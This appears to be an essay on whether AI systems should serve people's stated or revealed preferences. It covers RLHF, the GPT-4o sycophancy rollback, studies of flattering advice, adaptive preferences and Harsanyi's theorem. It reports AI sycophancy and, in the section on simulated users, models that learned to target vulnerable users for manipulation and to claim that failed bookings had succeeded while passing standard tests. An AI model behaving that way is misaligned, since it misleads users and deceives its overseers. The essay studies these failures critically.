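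Ranking feeds by something other than engagement does not automatically help users. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 American election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal rankings or to one of five alternatives, most of them designed to reduce political hostility. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility slightly. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so X's own ranking apparently did not maximize the time people spent there. But people reported slightly worse experiences, and the researchers found no effect on wellbeing. The alternatives were not designed to improve wellbeing and changed only desktop feeds, so a ranking built for that purpose might do better.

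Personalisation can also be useful. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings produced substantial gains for consumers compared with a list of bestsellers, though some people gained much more than others. The gains were in consumer surplus, roughly the difference between what something is worth to a buyer and what she pays. Economists infer that worth from choices, so the result assumes that buyers choose well, which is easier to accept for someone comparing products in a shop than for someone watching videos late at night.

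*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that recommenders cannot infer from behaviour what people want to want, and would have to ask them. This is a little too strong, since buying an app blocker would be some evidence that a user wants to watch less. But a video platform would rarely see that purchase, and asking the user is easier. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers built feeds from interviews about what people wanted to see. Participants approved of 56% of the posts in these feeds and disapproved of 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the baseline feeds.

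## Learning an objective from what people say and rate

A company that asks Ana at breakfast about her evenings, when the next video isn't tempting her, may learn more about her aims than it could from the app's log. She can also describe preferences about options she has never had, like the students who would have paid to get TikTok off their campus. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that circumstances can keep people from acting on their values. If a hospital has no day shifts, a nurse's choice to work nights shows only that she prefers it to not working there, but if asked, she can say that she would rather work days.

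Asking people also introduces errors. People want to look good, and their answers depend on how a question is worded. A patient may accept an operation when told that 90% of people survive it, but refuse the same operation when told that it kills 1 in 10. People also sometimes have to answer before they know how things will turn out. Ana can rate a restaurant after dinner, but if she rates advice about a quarrel with her sister as soon as she reads it, she is mostly guessing whether it will help.

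When people's words and behaviour conflict, it isn't obvious which to believe. In a study that Li cites, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple in the early 1930s. Staff turned them away only once in about 250 visits to hotels and restaurants. Yet when LaPiere later wrote to the same places, over nine in ten of those who replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. These replies may have been sincere, since LaPiere was now asking about a category of people, whereas the staff had met a polite couple at the desk.

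### From a click to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses stated preferences to train chatbots. Developers begin with a language model that can already predict text, and usually train it further on examples of good answers. They then take these steps:

1. The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same request.
2. A rater reads both and clicks on the one she prefers.
3. The developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score *r*. They adjust it to make the recorded clicks as likely as possible under the formula below.
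4. The chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because answers very unlike the ones people rated can score well without being any good.

*P*(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Boltzmann rationality gives the same formula when there are two options and *β* is 1. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention that researchers have extended that model from people's actions to their direct comparisons. If raters choose A 8 times in 10, the gap in scores is 1.39, the same gap that Ana's evenings implied between the app and the book.

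The predicted probability that a rater picks one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores. Adding 5 to both scores would leave it unchanged, so the clicks cannot show whether raters thought both answers were excellent or both were useless. The clicks also don't record how much the choice mattered to anyone, so when a reward model pools many raters' choices, eight people who slightly prefer A outweigh two who badly need B.

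*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economists, who put much of their effort into estimating people's objectives, with engineers, who typically take the objective as given and look for the best way to achieve it. People who build reward models do both. They estimate the reward *r* from clicks, which leaves it uncertain, and then optimise the estimate as if it were the objective.

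A variant called direct preference optimisation does without a separate reward model. It uses the change in the chatbot's own probabilities as the score:

*r*(A) = *λ* × ln(*π*(A) / *π*₀(A))

Here *π*₀(A) is the probability that the original model would write A, *π*(A) is the probability that it would now, and *λ* sets the penalty for moving away from the original. Developers put these scores into the logistic formula and adjust the chatbot until the formula's predictions fit the clicks. Suppose *λ* is 1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The gap between their scores is then ln 4, or 1.39, which again corresponds to raters choosing A 8 times in 10. This method is simpler to run, but it uses the same clicks, so it doesn't change what they mean.

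### What a rater's click means

Suppose Joan is paid to pick the more helpful of two answers to a request for a vegan lasagne recipe. She dislikes vegan food, but she clicks on the clearer recipe. Her click is a judgement about which recipe better meets a standard. It doesn't report what she prefers all things considered, let alone what would make her own life better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that people who train AI systems on such clicks typically conflate these judgements with preferences.

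They seem right, and the mistake matters because none of the usual reasons for relying on preferences applies to Joan's click. The constitutive claim is that people benefit when their own preferences are satisfied, but the lasagne is for someone else. People may be good judges of their own interests, but Joan is judging what is good for the cook, and her click may be evidence of that only if she knows about recipes. And a duty to defer to people about their own lives gives us no reason to defer to Joan about a stranger's dinner. Her click can still be useful if the aim is a helpful answer, as an examiner's marks are, but then someone has to defend the standard she applies.

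Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They add that researchers are replacing human raters with synthetic data and AI judges. The score from an AI judge that imitates Joan is even further removed from what the cook wants.

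A thumbs-up from the person who asked the question is different, because the answer affects her own life, but it can still mean several things. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to cancel dinner with her sister, and it tells her she was right to put herself first. She might give it a thumbs-up because the answer was quick or kind, because she thinks it is true, or because she hopes it is true.

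Ana's thumbs-up also probably would not count under Sobel's autonomy principle, which requires people to know how their answers will be used. She may tap it just to say thank you, without any view about how the chatbot should talk to other people.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call such excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy.

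OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used memory and given it newer data. The company's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weighting can cause this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 2 and a flattering one 1, while the thumbs signal scores them 1 and 3. If the main signal has a weight of 0.7 and the thumbs signal 0.3, the candid answer wins by 1.7 to 1.6. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 1.8 to 1.6.

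The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. This is much the same kind of evidence as the new training signal, so the trial was likely to miss the same fault. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

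OpenAI finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday, monitoring that included users' feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Users' feedback therefore helped to expose a problem that their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably helped to cause. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

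This is OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake, and it includes no figures. OpenAI made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much of the flattery was due to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The episode is better evidence that a system can please people in a trial and still be worse than the one it replaces.

### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattery affects people who ask for advice about a conflict. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

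The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds. Half, chosen at random, talked to an AI that endorsed what they had done, and the other half talked to one that disapproved.

People who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. Yet they rated the AI's answers 9% higher for quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. A developer who trained a chatbot on these ratings would push it towards flattery.

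The other two experiments used imagined conflicts and found larger effects on people's willingness to make amends. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering advice.

An earlier preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that the researchers told one AI in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The experiment had no neutral AI, so some of the difference may come from people giving in to criticism, and some of those people may have had nothing to apologise for. Willingness to apologise also doesn't measure the user's own wellbeing, and may matter more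 to the person waiting for the apology.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral AI, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In a study of 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the flattering AI did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but this result makes it more likely that their disapproving AI accounts for part of the gap they found.

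Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. All but a control group had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, often about something unwise they had done or were considering. People with the flattering AI found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. But they rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral AI. They spent no less time with other people and felt no better or worse in general.

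The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned to treat this measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. If the drop is real, its importance depends partly on one's theory of wellbeing. A hedonist could say that not much has gone wrong yet, because people felt about as good as they would have with a neutral AI. Someone who thinks friendship is good in itself has more reason to worry.

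### What users of Claude approved of

These participants knew they were in a study. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at ordinary use instead. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They used an AI classifier to find conversations that might do one of three things:

- **distort the user's beliefs**, for example by confirming that her colleagues are spying on her;
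- **replace her moral judgements**, for example by declaring her partner toxic;
- **replace her own actions**, for example by writing every message she sends to someone she is dating.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.

To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

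These conversations showed only a risk of harm. A smaller number showed signs that harm had happened. Approval was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had adopted the AI's moral judgement or acted on its words in a way that didn't reflect their own values. Some of the users in this second group had sent a message the AI wrote and immediately regretted it.

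One explanation is that people give an AI low ratings when they discover that its advice harmed them, and people who hold a false belief usually don't know it is false. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Regret was often one of the signs the classifier used to identify harm, so low ratings from users who expressed regret are not surprising. People who bother to rate a conversation may also be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Some of the approval may have been deserved, as when a frightened person asks for the exact words to send to her landlord and is grateful for them.

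Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model favoured answers that took over people's judgement. They had one version of Claude write 3,600 conversations designed to lead an AI into giving such answers, kept the 360 that seemed most likely to succeed, and had another version answer each of these 32 times. They then used a reward model trained to score helpful, honest and harmless answers highly to pick the best answer from samples of different sizes. If the reward model favoured answers that took over people's judgement, picking from larger samples should have produced more of them, but the proportion barely changed.

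This fits the distinction between Joan's click and Ana's thumbs-up. Users' own ratings suggested a clear preference for these answers, but a reward model trained on a standard did not clearly favor them. It did not penalize them either, and the AI that classified the answers was sometimes inconsistent, so the researchers may have missed a small effect.

### Better questions, later ratings and informed raters

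Defenders of ratings can reply that these problems come from asking for a quick thumbs-up, not from asking people what they think. Developers could ask a better question, ask it later, or ask people who know more.

Asking a better question would probably help. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people tried the flattering, neutral and challenging AIs without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to carry on with the flattering one. Those people were especially likely to say it understood them best, while people who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. So a developer who asked people which AI they wanted to keep talking to might train a very different chatbot from a developer who asked which was most objective. But flattery can distort that second answer too. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that participants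 praised the flattering AI for its objectivity about as often as the disapproving one.

Later ratings can be more informed because people may know more by then about what the advice did. Suppose 100 people get flattering advice and 80 approve of it straight away, while another 100 get candid advice and 60 approve. Over the next month, the flattering advice leads 30 of the 80 into arguments they could have avoided. If all 30 realise this and change their minds, approval of the flattering advice falls to 50, below the 60 for candid advice. If only 10 do, it falls to 70 and is still higher.

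Waiting therefore helps only if people can trace what happened back to the advice. Someone who sent a message and got an angry reply can do that fairly easily, but Ana may never learn why her sister stopped calling. Most of the users who adopted false beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' study showed no regret, and surveying them a month later would help only if something had changed their minds by then. Waiting would also slow the collection of ratings, and people who had stopped using the chatbot might not reply.

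The three-week study is an indirect test of this proposal. People kept rating the flattering AI as more helpful, and felt more understood by it as time went on, so a few weeks' experience did not put them off. But they rated each conversation just after it ended and didn't re-rate earlier advice in light of what had happened since. A more direct test would randomly assign people to receive flattering or candid advice and have them rate it both immediately and a month later. Researchers could then train one chatbot on the early ratings and another on the late ones, and compare how their users fared.

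Even if people still approve of the advice later, it may not have helped them. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of sustained conversations with AI, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to people's psychosocial health or wellbeing. People in one of the trials readily followed the AI's personal advice, according to the paper's title.

Whether better-informed raters would help depends on what they know. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Participants trusted the AI less, but flattery affected their judgements just as much. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, most people still chose the flattering AI after trying the alternatives. But neither team told people, before they answered, that the flattering advice had been picked or designed to take their side,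 and knowing this might well have changed their ratings. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may lose trust in a flattering AI once they can see what it is doing, as they would in an insincere friend.

Above all, Ana lacks her sister's side of the story. A developer could give both sides to an experienced counsellor and ask which answer would serve Ana better. This might produce much better advice, but the training target would be the counsellor's judgement of what is good for Ana, not her preference. To make that judgement, the counsellor would need some idea of what makes a life go well. Asking Ana again in a month would avoid relying on the counsellor's judgement, unless flattery had by then taught her to want more flattery.

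## When preferences adapt or are changed by the system that serves them

If flattery can make Ana want more flattery, how well a system satisfies her preferences depends partly on which preferences it gives her. Long before chatbots existed, philosophers were discussing how poverty and oppression can also change what people want.

### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to raise a problem for utilitarians who aim to satisfy people's wants. If somebody keeps the grapes from the fox, he seems to lose nothing, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his preferences are a poor defence of keeping them from him. Elster called preferences formed in this way adaptive.

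Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum found more serious examples among deprived people. Sen cited a survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were an especially deprived group, but hardly any of them said they were ill or in indifferent health, while almost half the widowers did. Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry part of southern India who had no reliable clean water but apparently saw nothing wrong with their situation. After a government programme taught them about health and sanitation, they began to demand water and electricity.

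Breakey distinguishes two criticisms of adaptive preferences. Elster objected that they are not autonomous. This mainly threatens the replacement claim, since there is less reason to defer to a preference that isn't really a person's own. Sen and Nussbaum objected that these preferences lead people away from things that are objectively good for them. If that is right, the constitutive claim is false, and contentment is poor evidence of wellbeing among people who have had to adapt.

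Someone who counts only informed preferences can answer part of Nussbaum's case, because the women's preferences changed when they learned more, so their informed preferences had not been satisfied before. This reply doesn't help with a woman who knows what she lacks and has stopped wanting it. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (2009), an article about young people who rejected higher education, describes Sen and Nussbaum as more concerned with self-abnegation than with the fox's kind of rationalisation. For example, a school-leaver who says degrees are worthless may be rationalising, while one who thinks university isn't for people like her may have lowered her idea of what she deserves.

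### Dismissing what deprived people say

Outsiders can easily misuse the idea of adaptation. Suppose a woman always eats after her husband and sons, and an aid worker concludes that she doesn't value her own health. She may value it a great deal and eat last because her husband would otherwise hit her. Her choice shows what she prefers among bad options, and she would benefit from better ones.

In *Adaptive preferences*, Khader warns that people who define adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy are especially likely to discount the perspectives of the deprived. She suggests defining these preferences by their relation to wellbeing instead, with a concept of wellbeing that leaves room for cultural differences. Many disabled people say their lives go well, and Elizabeth Barnes has made the related argument that people who attribute this to adaptation have usually already assumed that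 disability is bad for disabled people.

These warnings are a good reason to ask people about their alternatives before overruling them. But Khader's definition requires an idea of wellbeing that doesn't come from the preferences in question, so it can't be used by anyone who thinks wellbeing is simply the satisfaction of whatever preferences people have.

### Learning and deliberate change

Preferences can also change for good reasons. Another fox might eat a grape and find that it really is sour. A vixen might know the grapes are sweet but be unable to reach them, and so train herself to enjoy blackberries. Both stop trying to get the grapes, like the fox in the fable. If somebody brought a ladder, the fox in the fable would probably want the grapes again, but the fox who had tasted one would not. The vixen might or might not climb up, but she has not deceived herself. Elster's chapter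 opens with a remark by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm that the attitude of the fox in the fable would be good Buddhism if it didn't depend on an illusion about the grapes.

*Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* describes Hansel, who is easily distracted at work and wishes he wanted to work. He puts himself through conditioning until he does. Most people would regard his new desire as his own because he chose to have it. If his employer had secretly conditioned him to have the same desire, we would judge it differently. We therefore can't tell whether a change was legitimate just by looking at the new preference or at how well it is satisfied.

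### When the new preferences are satisfied

Suppose Ana now values an evening with friends at 3 and an evening on the app at 1. After heavy exposure to the app, she would value the evening with friends at 1 and the evening on the app at 4. A system that maximises the satisfaction of whatever preferences exist would change her preferences, because it could then achieve a score of 4 instead of 3. She would end up spending the evening on the app, which is worth only 1 by her present preferences.

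The system seems to have harmed Ana, but this is hard to defend on a pure satisfaction view, because she now wants evenings on the app and gets them. Parfit's example of an addictive drug raised a similar problem, but his addict took no pleasure in the injections, whereas we can suppose Ana enjoys her evenings.

*The Desire Machine* describes an extreme case, a machine that makes people want everything that actually happens. Nobody who used it would be frustrated again, or have any motive to change anything. The paper considers several ways for a desire theorist to explain why people shouldn't use it:

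- **Judge the change by the desires a person had before it.** This counts Ana's change as a loss, but it also implies that adults should have kept the desires they had as children.
- **Judge it by the desires she has afterwards.** This allows people to grow up, but it favours desires that are easy to satisfy, and the easiest are those for what is happening anyway.
- **Allow only changes that make her desires more coherent.** This may rule out the machine, but someone with no desires at all is perfectly coherent. It also shows only that using the machine is irrational, and not that her life there would go worse.
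- **Give satisfied desires more weight if their objects are more worth wanting.** If friendship has a weight of 1 and the app has a weight of 0.5, Ana's score falls from 3 to 2.

*The Desire Machine* favours weighting desires and accepts that this means giving up pure subjectivism. What is worth wanting can still vary from person to person, but it no longer depends only on what each person wants.

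### Arneson's pill

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined being offered a pill that would remove his attachment to his spouse, family, friends, philosophy and mountain biking. After taking it, he would want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. If this would raise his lifetime satisfaction, even after subtracting the frustration of his old desires, a theory that simply adds up satisfactions implies that he would be better off taking the pill. John Rawls complained that such theories treat us as "bare persons", ready to drop any loyalty for a more satisfying life.

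*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post about a version of this case, considers the reply that people are sometimes wrong about what is good for them. But people usually make this mistake by neglecting something they care about or will care about later. If Arneson refuses the pill, he never has the desires it would have given him, so he hasn't neglected them.

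Another reply is that giving someone the pill without his consent would wrong him even if it made him better off, just as the nurse wronged the sleeping patient by giving the vaccine. This explains why nobody may force the pill on Arneson, but not why taking it seems bad *for* him. People who love him would surely mourn what he had lost.

A defender can also deny that it would be bad for him. Heathwood (2024) argues in *From the Perspective of Prudence* that changing your desires to fit the world is just as good for you as changing the world to fit your desires. He is answering Dale Dorsey, who imagines Faith, a pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final tests, or take a pill that would make her permanently prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be a mistake, though he accepts that she would be equally well off either way.

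Heathwood suspects we are reacting to the mind-altering pill, to how long Faith has had her ambition, and to the impression that being an astronaut is a greater achievement. He therefore describes Riesen, who is deciding whether to paint his house white or grey. Riesen prefers white, but would come to prefer grey if he thought a little longer, and he will be glad of whichever he picks. It doesn't seem to matter to his wellbeing whether he stops thinking now. Heathwood also imagines Steven, a depressed man who will always live in chilly North Dakota. Two drugs would cure him equally well, but one would make him prefer cold weather and the other warm. He should clearly take the one that makes him prefer the cold, though at present he doesn't care.

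These cases show that preferences people don't yet have can matter to their wellbeing. They are less convincing as a defence of Arneson's pill, because Riesen isn't attached to white paint and would change his mind by thinking. In Arneson's case, how long he has loved Sam may be part of what makes losing that love bad for him, so we can't dismiss it as a distraction.

The forum post instead defends "preference-affecting" views, on which it is good to satisfy preferences but neutral to create satisfied ones. On one version, a preference counts only if it would exist whatever we did. Ana's preference for her friends already exists, so the system leaves her worse off by 2, and her new enthusiasm for the app doesn't make up for it. To get the right answer about Steven, we could count frustrated new preferences against a change without counting satisfied ones in its favour. But then learning the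 cello would look like a bad idea for Ana, since her frustration with her bowing would count against it and her new love of playing wouldn't offset that. The post also mentions a hybrid view that allows a change if the gain is large enough, but we would have to decide how large.

### Eight rules for whose preferences count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their version of reinforcement learning, the person's reward function can change, and the system's actions can influence how it changes. Her state of mind, *θ*, includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score she would give, in that state of mind, to action *a*, which takes the world from *s* to *s*′. The designer has to decide which *θ* to use to score each step.

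The researchers compare eight rules. To apply them to Ana, suppose the system plans for 12 months. Without it, she would see her friends throughout, and her preferences would stay the same. If it exposes her to the app, she spends the whole year there, and her preferences change at the end of the first month. Using the values above for each month, the totals are:

| Rule | Preferences that count | App against friends | What it permits or blocks |
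|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those she has each month | 45 against 36 | Permits influence that pays off later |
| Final | Those she ends up with | 48 against 36 | Permits almost any influence |
| Initial | Those she starts with | 12 against 36 | Blocks this change, but can lock in bad preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | 12 against 36 | Blocks help in improving on those preferences |
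| Constrained real-time | Those she has each month, if they develop as they would have without the system | Not allowed | Blocks all influence, including useful teaching |
| Myopic | Her current ones, one month at a time | 1 against 3 | Blocks slow manipulation, but permits quick tricks |
| Privileged | Those the designer thinks correct | 12 against 36, or 48 against 12 | Depends on the designer's judgement |
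| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Not allowed | Blocks anything that is worse than inaction by any of them |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to the real-time rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They compare the usual way of training chatbots on ratings to the final rule, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and by then it may have flattered or misled them.

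Under the real-time rule, exposing Ana to the app loses 2 in the first month and gains 1 in every later month, so it yields a net gain only if the system plans at least four months ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases with one irreversible change, a system that looks far enough ahead will bring the change about if average satisfaction would be higher afterward than it could ever be without the change. Planning over shorter periods isn't always safer. Clickbait gets an immediate click but makes people trust the site less, and only a system that looks ahead will take the lost trust into account.

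The initial rule protects Ana because she starts with preferences we approve of. Carroll and colleagues also describe Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he became a believer. If he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, following the initial rule means keeping him a believer, even if he later has doubts. Having the system relearn his preferences every year may not help, since he would probably ask for more conspiracy theories.

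Following someone's initial preferences can even lead a system to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate it once he became one. A system that followed his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he was.

Carroll and colleagues propose their own rule, ParetoUD. It permits a policy only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the permitted policies, it picks one that no other beats by one set of preferences without doing worse by another. Suppose the system could find Ana a choir worth 4 a month by her present preferences and 2 by her possible later ones. If the system does nothing, she sees her friends, which is worth 3 and 1, so the choir would pass. If the only options were her friends and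 the app, the system would have to leave her alone. They admit that the rule is often this cautious and that "doing nothing" can be hard to define.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe a change we would welcome. If we replace the app with a demanding course that Ana comes to love, the totals in the table stay the same. Calculating what each rule would do doesn't always tell us which changes are legitimate. Better measurement alone wouldn't solve this problem, because Carroll and colleagues already assume that the designer knows exactly what the person's preferences are and how they would change.

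### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users to see whether the models would learn to exploit such incentives. The models learned to encourage harmful behaviour when users rewarded them for it, and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. In simulated therapy conversations, they learned to single out vulnerable users for manipulation, even when these made up only 2% of the total, while treating the others appropriately.

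The manipulative models often did no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Further safety training and filtering the training data with AI judges helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

The researchers acknowledge that the simulated feedback wasn't always realistic. The results therefore show what training can produce if some users reward it, but not how many real users would, or whether anyone's preferences would change for long. They also suggest that a high average rating could hide serious harm to a small group.

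### Limits on how far a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that systems will inevitably influence people's preferences, so designers should govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Their system would try to improve a person's wellbeing within five limits:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, her goals, her identity and her values.
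- **Reflective endorsement:** she should not reject what happened when she looks back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not worsen factual errors that shape her preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** if it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

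Several of these limits might not protect Ana. By the end of the year she would approve of her evenings on the app. The final rule permitted the change for that reason, and the test of reflective endorsement could permit it too. She need not believe anything false, and if the system had changed her values along with her habits, the two might conflict very little. *Recommended Selves* suggested that recommenders would have to ask people what they want to want, but a system that can change someone's wants may be able to change that answer too.

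The proposal would therefore rely heavily on bounded influence, which depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran say the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and what a human tutor would do in education. They leave open how large a change from the baseline to allow, and they present no experiments, so nobody has yet shown that engineers could measure such changes well enough to enforce the limits.

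They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. A tight limit measured from that baseline could have ruled out the programme that Nussbaum described, because it changed what the women wanted. Designers could allow the programme by choosing a baseline in which the women had already learned about clean water and nutrition. But they would then need to explain why the women should have had this knowledge, and they could not do so by appealing to the women's earlier contentment.

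## Combining the preferences of many people

Even if a designer solved the problem of Ana's changing preferences and knew exactly what every user wanted, she would still have to decide what to do when users wanted different things. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi 1955) presents a theorem that seems to imply she should add up their utilities. Unlike Harsanyi's argument about an impartial observer, the theorem doesn't require anyone to imagine being somebody else.

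### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory. We can therefore give her a utility function *u*ᵢ such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.
2. The ranking of lotteries as better or worse for society obeys the same axioms.
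3. If everyone likes one lottery at least as much as another, it is at least as good for society. If someone also prefers it, it is better.

It follows that the goodness of an outcome *x* is a weighted sum of people's utilities, with positive weights:

*G*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*)

A simple case shows why utilities are added. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a utility of 1 with a holiday and 0 without. We could toss a coin to decide whether both go or neither does, or to decide which one of them goes. Either way, each has a half chance of going, so both are indifferent between the two tosses. By premise 3, the tosses are equally good for society. Premise 2 then implies that *G*(both) + *G*(neither) = *G*(Ann only) + *G*(Bob only). If we set *G*(neither) at 0, the value of both going is the value of only Ann going plus the value of only Bob going.

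Someone who cares about equality may prefer the toss that sends both or neither, because Ann and Bob are then sure to end up equal. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that such a person has a principled reason to reject premise 3. Premise 2 is also open to doubt. It implies that if it is equally good for Ann or Bob to have the only holiday, tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ann. The economist Peter Diamond objected that the toss is fairer.

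Unanimous preferences can also rest on conflicting beliefs. Suppose two neighbours would both rather go to court than settle, because each is 80% sure of winning. They can't both be right, so their agreement is a poor reason to think going to court is better. Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who argue that we should defer to people about their tastes but not about the facts.

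Despite these objections, AI researchers still use the theorem. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* to justify considering only weighted sums when a system has to serve people who disagree.

### Whether these utilities measure wellbeing

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not shown that the utilities he added up were amounts of wellbeing. Suppose Ann could have a wellbeing of 0, 25 or 100, and is indifferent between a certain 25 and a 50–50 gamble between 0 and 100. Her utilities for these outcomes are 0, 0.5 and 1. If Bob is like her, raising Ann from 0 to 25 adds as much to total utility as raising Bob from 25 to 100. But a utilitarian who adds up wellbeing thinks the change for Bob is three times as good.

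Greaves replies that the objection assumes we already have a scale on which 25 and 100 mean something. We may know that one outcome is better for Ann than another without there being any fact about how much better. She tentatively concludes that before decision theory, words such as "wellbeing" did not refer to one precise scale. On this view, Harsanyi was free to choose a scale based on gambles and ask whether utilitarianism was true on that scale. Greaves considers the Sen-Weymark critique a minor dispute about words.

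In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) considers a different reply, from John Broome and Mathias Risse. He grants that they identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but still finds their reply inadequate.

Greaves's reply is convincing if nothing except Ann's attitude to gambles could determine the size of her gains. A hedonist can deny this, because if pleasures have intensities, Ann's choices between gambles may not match them.

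Harsanyi took the rankings in his theorem to be people's preferences, while Greaves takes them to show what is better for each person. She points out that the two readings are equivalent if a preference-satisfaction theory is true. Someone who rejects the constitutive claim can't use people's actual preferences in the theorem and then call the result a sum of wellbeing.

### Comparing one person with another

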